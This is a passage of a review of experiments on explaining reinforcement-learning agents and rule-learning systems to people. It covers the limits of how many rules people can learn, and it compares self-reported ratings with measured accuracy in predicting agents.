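| One | 57% (16 of 28) | 50% (12 of 24) |
| Two | 42% (14 of 33) | 51% (19 of 37) |
| Three | 52% (15 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |

These figures understate how well people played, because the program prioritized asking about moves that were wrong or slow. The differences are in the same direction as in the main results for two and three moves, but they are small.

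Few people could state the strategy. A high-quality answer had to include every part of the rule, in the right order and without ambiguity. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers from people given explanations met this standard, as did 1 of 33 from people given none. For three-move wins, no answers in either group met it. So people who played correctly often couldn't explain their moves in terms of the rule.

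Ai and colleagues also tested students taking a cognitive systems course, but only nine had suitable scores on the first test, and only two of those learned without explanations. The students' results were too variable to support or contradict the other results.

### The cognitive window

To explain why the same kind of explanation helped in one case and harmed in another, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window". They first define the explanatory effect of a set of rules:

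effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

If people choose the right move 60% of the time with explanations and 50% without, the effect is +10 percentage points. The rules are beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. The window sets two limits, one on learning the rules and one on using them.

The limit on learning depends on how many sets of rules a person might have to consider. Suppose the rules follow m templates and use p predicates, and each rule has at most j conditions. To write one rule, you choose a template, a predicate for the conclusion and a predicate for each condition, which gives m × p^(1+j) possibilities. For n rules there are

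m^n × p^((1+j)n)

possibilities. With four templates, three predicates and two conditions per rule, one rule can take 4 × 3³ = 108 forms. Two rules can take 108² = 11,664 forms together, and three can take 1,259,712. Each extra rule multiplies the total by 108. Ai and colleagues conjecture that any group of people can search only up to a certain size, and that explanations harm them when the rules come from a larger space.

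They estimated this size from how much of the three-move strategy people could describe. The limit was about two rules for the online participants and four for the students. They count only two predicates, one for moving and one for pairs, so one rule has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. Two rules then have 1,024 forms, and four have about a million. The full three-move strategy takes seven rules, which have about 34 billion forms.

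An earlier program that learned chess endgames allowed up to 7 ± 2 rules in a definition, based on the supposed capacity of short-term memory. If the new estimates are right, that limit was too high.

The limit on use concerns the mental work of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A predicate, a variable and the value "true" each cost 1, and other items cost one for each character. A board costs 10, which is 1 for the predicate that represents it and 9 for its squares. Finding one legal move then costs 34:

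| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Ask for a move from this board | "move", the board, an unknown next board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Find one | "move", the board, the next board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Confirm the answer | "true" | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

According to the conjecture, rules can help only if they take less work to apply than a solution that uses the minimum of background knowledge, here MIGO's. For winning in one move, the two systems' rules take the same amount of work, so explanations should not help. For winning in two, counting pairs takes less work than checking replies, and the rules are short enough to learn. The three-move rule also takes less work than MIGO's, but it is too long to learn.

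### Does the window explain the harm?

All three results fit the window, but they aren't a very strict test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on learning from the same experiment in which they observed the harm. The three strategies also differ in many ways besides the number of rules. The three-move explanation covers more future moves, takes longer to read, and comes with more complicated pictures, any of which could have confused people. A stronger test would measure the limit in one game and use it to predict which explanations would be harmful in another.

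It is unclear whether the first formula measures how hard a rule is to use once people have been told it. A large space of possible rules makes a rule hard to discover, but these participants were told the answer, and the students in the chemistry experiment could apply rules that almost none of them could find. However, the explanations in the Island Game described particular positions, so people may still have had to work out the general rule themselves. If so, stating the three-move rule in a sentence might have done less harm, but the experiment did not include a group that was given the rule this way.

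The window also doesn't account for names. A predicate counts as 1 whether it is called "pair" or "pred1", although Muggleton and colleagues found that familiar names helped. Two sets of rules can therefore be rated equally easy when most readers would find one easier.

Ai and colleagues think people were harmed because they remembered only part of the rule. This is plausible, and could happen even in ordinary noughts and crosses. Suppose again that X holds the top-left square and O the top-middle. A player who remembers only "make exactly one pair" might take the bottom-right corner. O then blocks in the centre, which gives O a pair of its own, and correct play now leads to a draw. Someone who had never heard the rule might have looked further ahead and found a winning move.

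A program might be able to detect such misunderstandings. In one demonstration, Ai and colleagues gave Metagol a single move by a participant who had missed an immediate win. Metagol produced a rule that would explain the move as an attempt to stop the opponent from taking a whole island. A tutor could use a rule like this to correct the player's actual mistake instead of repeating the full strategy, but Ai and colleagues have not tested this with learners.

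If the limit really is two to four rules, many policies that researchers call readable would exceed it. NUDGE needed five to eight rules for its main games, and Yang and colleagues used up to 150. However, the estimate comes from rules that refer to one another, so a player can't apply the three-move rule without the two-move rule. People may cope with more rules when each is useful by itself, like NUDGE's rule for avoiding an enemy.

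### Teaching rules in sequence

Teaching a long strategy in parts might keep each lesson inside the window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with sorting. Participants had to arrange fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. They also learned to merge two sorted rows of fruit, which is one step in merge sort, an efficient method that builds longer and longer sorted rows.

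Some participants learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Within each order, half also received explanations of merging, made from rules that a version of Metagol had learned. The explanations showed which pieces of fruit to compare and which to place next. Nobody received explanations of sorting, and everyone finished with a sorting test.

Learning to merge first should make sorting easier to learn, because the merging rule can be reused, as options are. With a rule for merging, the program needed three more rules to sort and had eight predicates to choose from. Without it, the program needed five rules and had six predicates. By the paper's measure, someone who already knows how to merge has a search space of 8³ = 512, compared with 6⁵ = 7,776 for someone who doesn't.

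The analysis covered 79 of 124 people recruited online, again those with average scores on a preliminary test. People who learned merging first sorted significantly better at the end (p = 0.001). But they had also trained on sorting just before the final test, while the others had worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule out effects of how recently people had practised.

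Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. The window predicted this for merging, because the learned rules were already the minimum solution and saved no mental work. However, a null result in groups of about 20 is weak support, because a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The explanations may still have changed how people sorted. The researchers compared each person's weighings with those of standard sorting algorithms, including quick sort, which picks one item, divides the others into lighter and heavier ones, and repeats this within each part. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quick sort at least once in training and 13 did so in the test (p = 0.031). Attempts that resembled quick sort scored 0.83 on average, where 1 is a perfect order, and the same people's other attempts scored 0.73.

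Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations, combined with the right learning order, helped people adopt an efficient strategy that also worked better. But they compared strategies only within the group that received explanations. People who learned merging first without explanations scored an average of 0.87 when they used something like merge sort and 0.83 otherwise. Weighting each group's scores by how often people used each strategy gives averages of about 0.75 with explanations and 0.83 without. The difference may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the new strategies made the group with explanations better at sorting.

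The study does not resolve the problem of the three-move rule. A natural approach would be to teach people to win in two moves, check that they can, and only then explain how to win in three. The Island Game experiment instead mixed the three depths in one short training session.

### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game and sorting studies, people wrote the templates that turned learned rules into explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) asked whether large language models could do this instead. They taught people a general strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, which is to choose the test that will rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, whatever its result.

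The researchers scored each choice by how much information the test was expected to provide. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into four and four provides 1 bit, while one that splits them into one and seven provides about 0.54 bits. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

An inductive logic programming system learned the strategy as a set of rules. Language models trained on computer code described what the rules did, other language models turned these descriptions into explanations, and a third set of models rated the explanations. The researchers checked the highest-rated ones for errors and chose from among them. They then compared 40 people who learned alone, 62 who received the language models' explanations, and 42 who received short explanations by experts. Everyone practised on circuits and then faced new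 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The best approach is the same in all three, so the last two tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

The groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, the expert explanations led to better choices in circuits than learning alone (p = 0.046) or the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations were no better than learning alone.

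This second analysis is only suggestive. Performance on a single problem is a rough way to identify able learners. The researchers also tried several other divisions, including one by reading time, which made it more likely that some difference would appear by chance. They describe these results as exploratory.

The ratings by language models are more informative. The models rated the new explanations higher than the handwritten templates from the Island Game and sorting studies, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. Yet the new explanations didn't improve people's choices, whereas the plainer ones in the Island Game had helped with two-move wins. Ai and colleagues note that the expert explanations in their own trial were brief and focused on the main decision, while those from the language models were long and well organised. A detailed explanation can get a high rating from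 a judge who doesn't have to remember it while solving a problem.

This study also describes the earlier work a little too favourably. It counts the sorting experiment as a success for ultra-strong learning and says its explanations helped people rediscover merge sort. But in that experiment, explanations did not significantly raise scores, and the clear increase in merge sort, from 2 people to 9, was in a group that received no explanations. The evidence that learned rules make people perform better therefore comes mainly from the chemistry test and the two-move positions in the Island Game.

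### Learning the game or predicting the player

Michie's standard measures whether people get better at the task, but a user of a reinforcement-learning agent often needs to know what the agent will do. Even in noughts and crosses, someone can play perfectly without being able to predict the agent's moves. When X holds the top-left square and O the top-middle one, X can force a win by taking the middle-left square, the bottom-left square or the centre. A person who has learned the game perfectly may choose any of these, while an agent may always take the centre. That person would score full marks in the Island Game but could still predict the agent's move wrongly.

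The difference between learning to predict an agent and learning to do its task is larger when the agent makes mistakes. For example, NLRL's block-stacking agent moves at random when every block is on the floor. Someone who had learned to stack blocks from its other moves would expect a sensible first move. To predict this agent, they would have to learn its flaw, which would not make them better at stacking.

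MIPlain avoids this problem because its rules describe correct play in a small game. The board has nine squares, and the player has to plan at most three of their own moves. Most learned policies are imperfect and cover far more situations, and their rules would also need translating before most users could read them. In the Island Game, people saw text and pictures for particular positions, so the results measure the effect of a whole teaching method based on learned rules. They don't measure how well people would do with the printed rules that NLRL or NUDGE produces.

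None of these experiments included a neural agent either. Participants who learned alone from examples and correct answers were the right comparison for Michie's purpose. To find out whether a relational policy is easier to understand than a flat neural one, researchers would have to explain both to similar people and ask them what each agent will do next.

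## Do people who say they understand an agent predict it correctly?

Participants in *CausalXRL* rated one kind of explanation an average of 4.63 for understanding and 4.50 for satisfaction. The paper concludes that they found the explanations highly effective.

If such ratings correlate with correct predictions, people's preference for HEX-RL's graph-based explanations is evidence that those explanations work. Otherwise, the preference only shows which explanations people would rather read.

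### Guessing what Ms. Pac-Man wants

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested this link directly. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, which become edible temporarily after the player eats an energy pill. The researchers trained four flat neural agents, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly.

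The 100 participants saw moments from the game, each with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- a chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps;
- a sentence giving its next action;
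- a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected its next action.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. After each set of four questions, they rated how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well the explanation had helped them understand it. The third column below is the sum of the reported results for "confident" and "very confident" answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
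|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated the next-action sentence almost as highly for understanding as the video, but their predictions were correct nearly twice as often with the video. They rated the expected rewards lowest, even though their predictions with them were the second most accurate. Ranking the explanations by these ratings would have put the best one first but the other three in the wrong order.

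Participants' confidence was hardly a better guide to whether their answers were right. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. With the next-action sentence, 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right, no better than guessing.

Some of the accuracy figures also overstate what people understood. With the expected rewards, participants identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. With the next-action sentence, they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, so they would have identified that agent about 36% of the time even if the sentence had been uninformative.

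The paper reports no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease and understanding. This result is less certain than the differences between explanations, because each person answered only four questions per kind of explanation. Someone who could identify half of all goals would get at most one of four right about 31% of the time, and this noise can hide a real correlation. Some participants also said that the task or the explanations had confused them. But each accuracy in the table is based on 400 answers, so the mismatch between the next-action sentence and the video is unlikely to be noise.

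### The same policy in four forms

Those four explanations contained different information. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) instead kept the policy the same and changed only its presentation. The policy, a decision tree three levels deep, drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It came from a collection of policies that people had specified.

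Each of the 231 participants saw the policy in one of four forms: the tree itself, a text generated from it, a modified text with simpler wording and better layout, or a program made of if-else statements. They first watched short clips and predicted what the car would do next, four times without an explanation and then four times with one. They chose from five options and gave their confidence. The researchers calculated

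score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before,

where δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone gets three of four right with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation, and all four right with a confidence of 0.8 afterwards. The two sums are 1.2 and 3.2, so the score is 2.0.

This score can also rise just because people become more confident. If someone gets three of four predictions right both times but their confidence goes from 0.4 to 0.8, they score 0.8 without predicting any better. Tambwekar and Gombolay therefore also counted correct predictions. After adjusting for earlier performance, they estimate that people with the tree answered 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the modified text and 1.14 more than people with the basic text, and both differences were significant.

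Participants rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance, but it is the only reported advantage of either text over the tree in the ratings. Participants rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program. Trust did not differ significantly between the four forms.

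The text forms helped less, relative to the tree and the program, among people with more computing experience. People with little experience were more likely to find the program unhelpful, and one wrote that it had made them doubt their first answer. These results are less certain because only 46 participants reported any computing experience, or about a dozen for each form.

Before making any predictions, participants watched a one-minute video of the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude towards the agent, but they did not predict its behaviour any worse. Seeing one crash can therefore lower people's ratings of an agent, even when the policy and its explanation stay the same.

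Trust ratings have a similar problem. In a separate part of its human study, *ReShap* has people watch pairs of clips, one showing the original policy and one showing a readable version, and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. The paper calls this "trust calibration", but the ratings alone can't show whether people trust the more reliable agent more.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

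Participants could look at the driving policy while they predicted the car's actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could use what they had learned from earlier explanations. They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an artificial intelligence course.

In the study's simple strategy game, the agent had to attack an object in one of four parts of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice. One group saw the choice explained with heatmaps, one with bar charts that split the expected reward into six parts, and one with both. A control group saw only the choice and its result.

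At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as maximising the score, with small additions for finer points and deductions for errors. This measures understanding better than a rating does, because people have to come up with the description themselves. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone was enough to produce a significant difference.

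The same group did not predict consistently better. At three of the 14 decisions, it had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the control group predicted this correctly and gave that reason, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong target. As with the three-move rule in the Island Game, people may have remembered too much or too little of the explanations to apply them correctly.

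The evidence that the explanations did harm is weak. If the four groups had ranked in random order at each of the 14 decisions, the combined group would have come last and the control group first about once on average, and three or more times in about one experiment in ten. Anderson and colleagues examine these decisions qualitatively and argue against averaging over all 14 because the situations differed so much.

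At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. At others, no group did better than guessing. At one of these, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally. Only 19 people predicted this, and 68% of them had seen the reward charts. The charts may have helped there, but most people who saw them still predicted wrongly.

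The charts also showed a flaw that prediction questions could easily miss. The agent had learned to expect large losses from hitting its own allies, even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit allies at random during training and its estimates still included those accidents. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the charts. A developer would want to know about the flaw even if it never changed the agent's choice of target.

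### When a shorter explanation saves no time

An option's name is shorthand for behavior that people have to learn. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) studied a similar shorthand in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants learned that a character called Alice moves up in one half of a maze and down in the other, and stays still if the way is blocked. They then used decision trees to predict another agent's next move. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint, while a contrastive tree sometimes showed only that the agent would do the same as Alice.

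The researchers generated the policies at random instead of training them on reward, which allowed them to control the size of the trees. A small tree was three levels deep with four or five endpoints, and a large one was five levels deep with nine or ten. Both kinds of tree matched the policy in at least 99% of test states. Participants used both kinds for every combination of sizes:

| Size of the trees | Time to answer | Rated difficulty |
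|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete quicker | Complete easier |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both large | Complete quicker | No significant difference |

The contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were about half the size. Accuracy also did not differ significantly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's policy may take as much effort as a smaller tree saves. An unfamiliar option name could require similar extra effort, although nobody has tested this. The trees in the experiment had to fit on a screen, so a contrastive explanation might still help when the complete one is very long.

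Ratings again did not match response times. When both trees were large, participants answered faster with the complete one but did not rate it as significantly easier. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited because they failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who were relatively good at the task.

### Do people who rate explanations highly perform better?

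The largest of these comparisons found only a very weak link between ratings and accuracy. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters with advice from a virtual agent. Each person received one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the study involved no reinforcement learning.

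Participants rated the agent's explainability on 30 statements, for a maximum of 210 points. Average ratings ranged from 145 among people shown probability scores to 177 among people shown how the situation would have to change for the agent to choose another answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who received no explanations still gave the agent 158 points, close to the 164 from people shown decision trees. Their ratings must have reflected something other than explanations, perhaps a general impression of the agent.

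Across all participants, the correlation between rated explainability and accuracy was 0.15, so ratings account for about 2% of the variance in accuracy. Even this link may not mean that good explanations improved people's answers. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so those who were doing well may have rated the explanations higher at the end. Rated explainability correlated much more strongly with trust (0.56), which was also self-reported.

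These experiments give little reason to accept a rating as evidence of understanding unless researchers have also tested that understanding. Ratings and accuracy can agree, as in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, where the video had the best of both.

### Measuring what people do

"Objective" evaluation can mean two things. *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses the term for measurements that don't involve people, such as an explanation's faithfulness and stability, and warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations. Gyevnar and Towers use it for measurements of what people do with an explanation. Both kinds are useful, because a faithful explanation can be impossible to follow, and people may predict an agent correctly from an explanation that gives the wrong reason.

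Gyevnar and Towers propose that researchers first decide who an explanation is for and what it should help that person do. They call an explanation's ability to change what people do "actionability". A developer looking for faults might, for example, identify which option the agent rates lowest. When people work with an agent, researchers could count conflicts, such as when the person and the agent attempt the same subtask or block each other's way. In the cooking game, such a count might have shown whether the agent's messages helped players coordinate, even if their scores stayed the same.

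Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, partly because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Ratings also let researchers check whether confident people are right. They warn that someone with a strong but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

### What a fair comparison must hold constant

None of the experiments in this section compared a hierarchical or relational policy with a flat one. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the explanation from differences in how the agents behave.

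Suppose the hierarchical parcel robot always walks along a row and then along a column. The flat robot mixes the two directions, because this takes equally few steps. Both robots deliver every parcel in the same time, but the hierarchical one is easier to predict just from watching it. Participants who predict the next move might then get these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Improvement |
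|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hierarchical robot | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Flat robot | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Both explanations helped equally, and the whole difference between 75% and 55% came from the robots' walking habits. A researcher who tested people only with explanations might credit the subgoals with that 20-point advantage. Adding a group without explanations for each robot would reveal the mistake.

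A researcher could also train the flat network to copy the hierarchical robot's moves, so that participants watch identical deliveries. The flat network can copy those moves exactly only if they depend only on the current state.

If hierarchical robots do tend to move in more regular ways, that benefits users, but it doesn't show whether people understand subgoals. A designer could perhaps get the same benefit by rewarding a flat robot for regular routes. It is therefore reasonable to remove this difference in behaviour, even though it comes from the hierarchy itself.

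A more capable agent may be easier to predict because it usually does the sensible thing, or harder because it uses a strategy people haven't thought of. Participants should also see recordings in which both agents are equally successful, since one crash was enough to worsen people's attitudes in the driving study.

The explanations being compared need similar wording and presentation. In the driving study, changing only the presentation of a policy made a difference of more than one correct answer in four. If a study described the hierarchical policy's subgoals in plain sentences but showed a heatmap for the flat policy, its results would partly reflect the difference between sentences and heatmaps. If one explanation mentions the key and the door, the other should be able to use the same words.

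Length is harder to handle. Making both explanations equally long may remove a real advantage of the hierarchy, but if one is much shorter, people may just benefit from having less to read. One solution, suggested by the maze experiment, is to test short and long versions of both.

Researchers also have to control how long people study the explanations. In the strategy game, seeing heatmaps and charts together added more time to every decision than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. A long explanation may fail under a strict time limit because people can't finish it, or seem better without a limit only because people spend longer thinking about the agent. Reporting accuracy and time separately makes both problems visible. Boggess and colleagues did this in their study of robot teams,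 and they also varied which explanation people saw first so that practice would not favour either one.

Finally, researchers would need to repeat the comparison in two kinds of task, because a hierarchy may suit a room with a key and a door but offer little in a game of quick reactions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* scored many policies without human participants and found that no type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance in every task.
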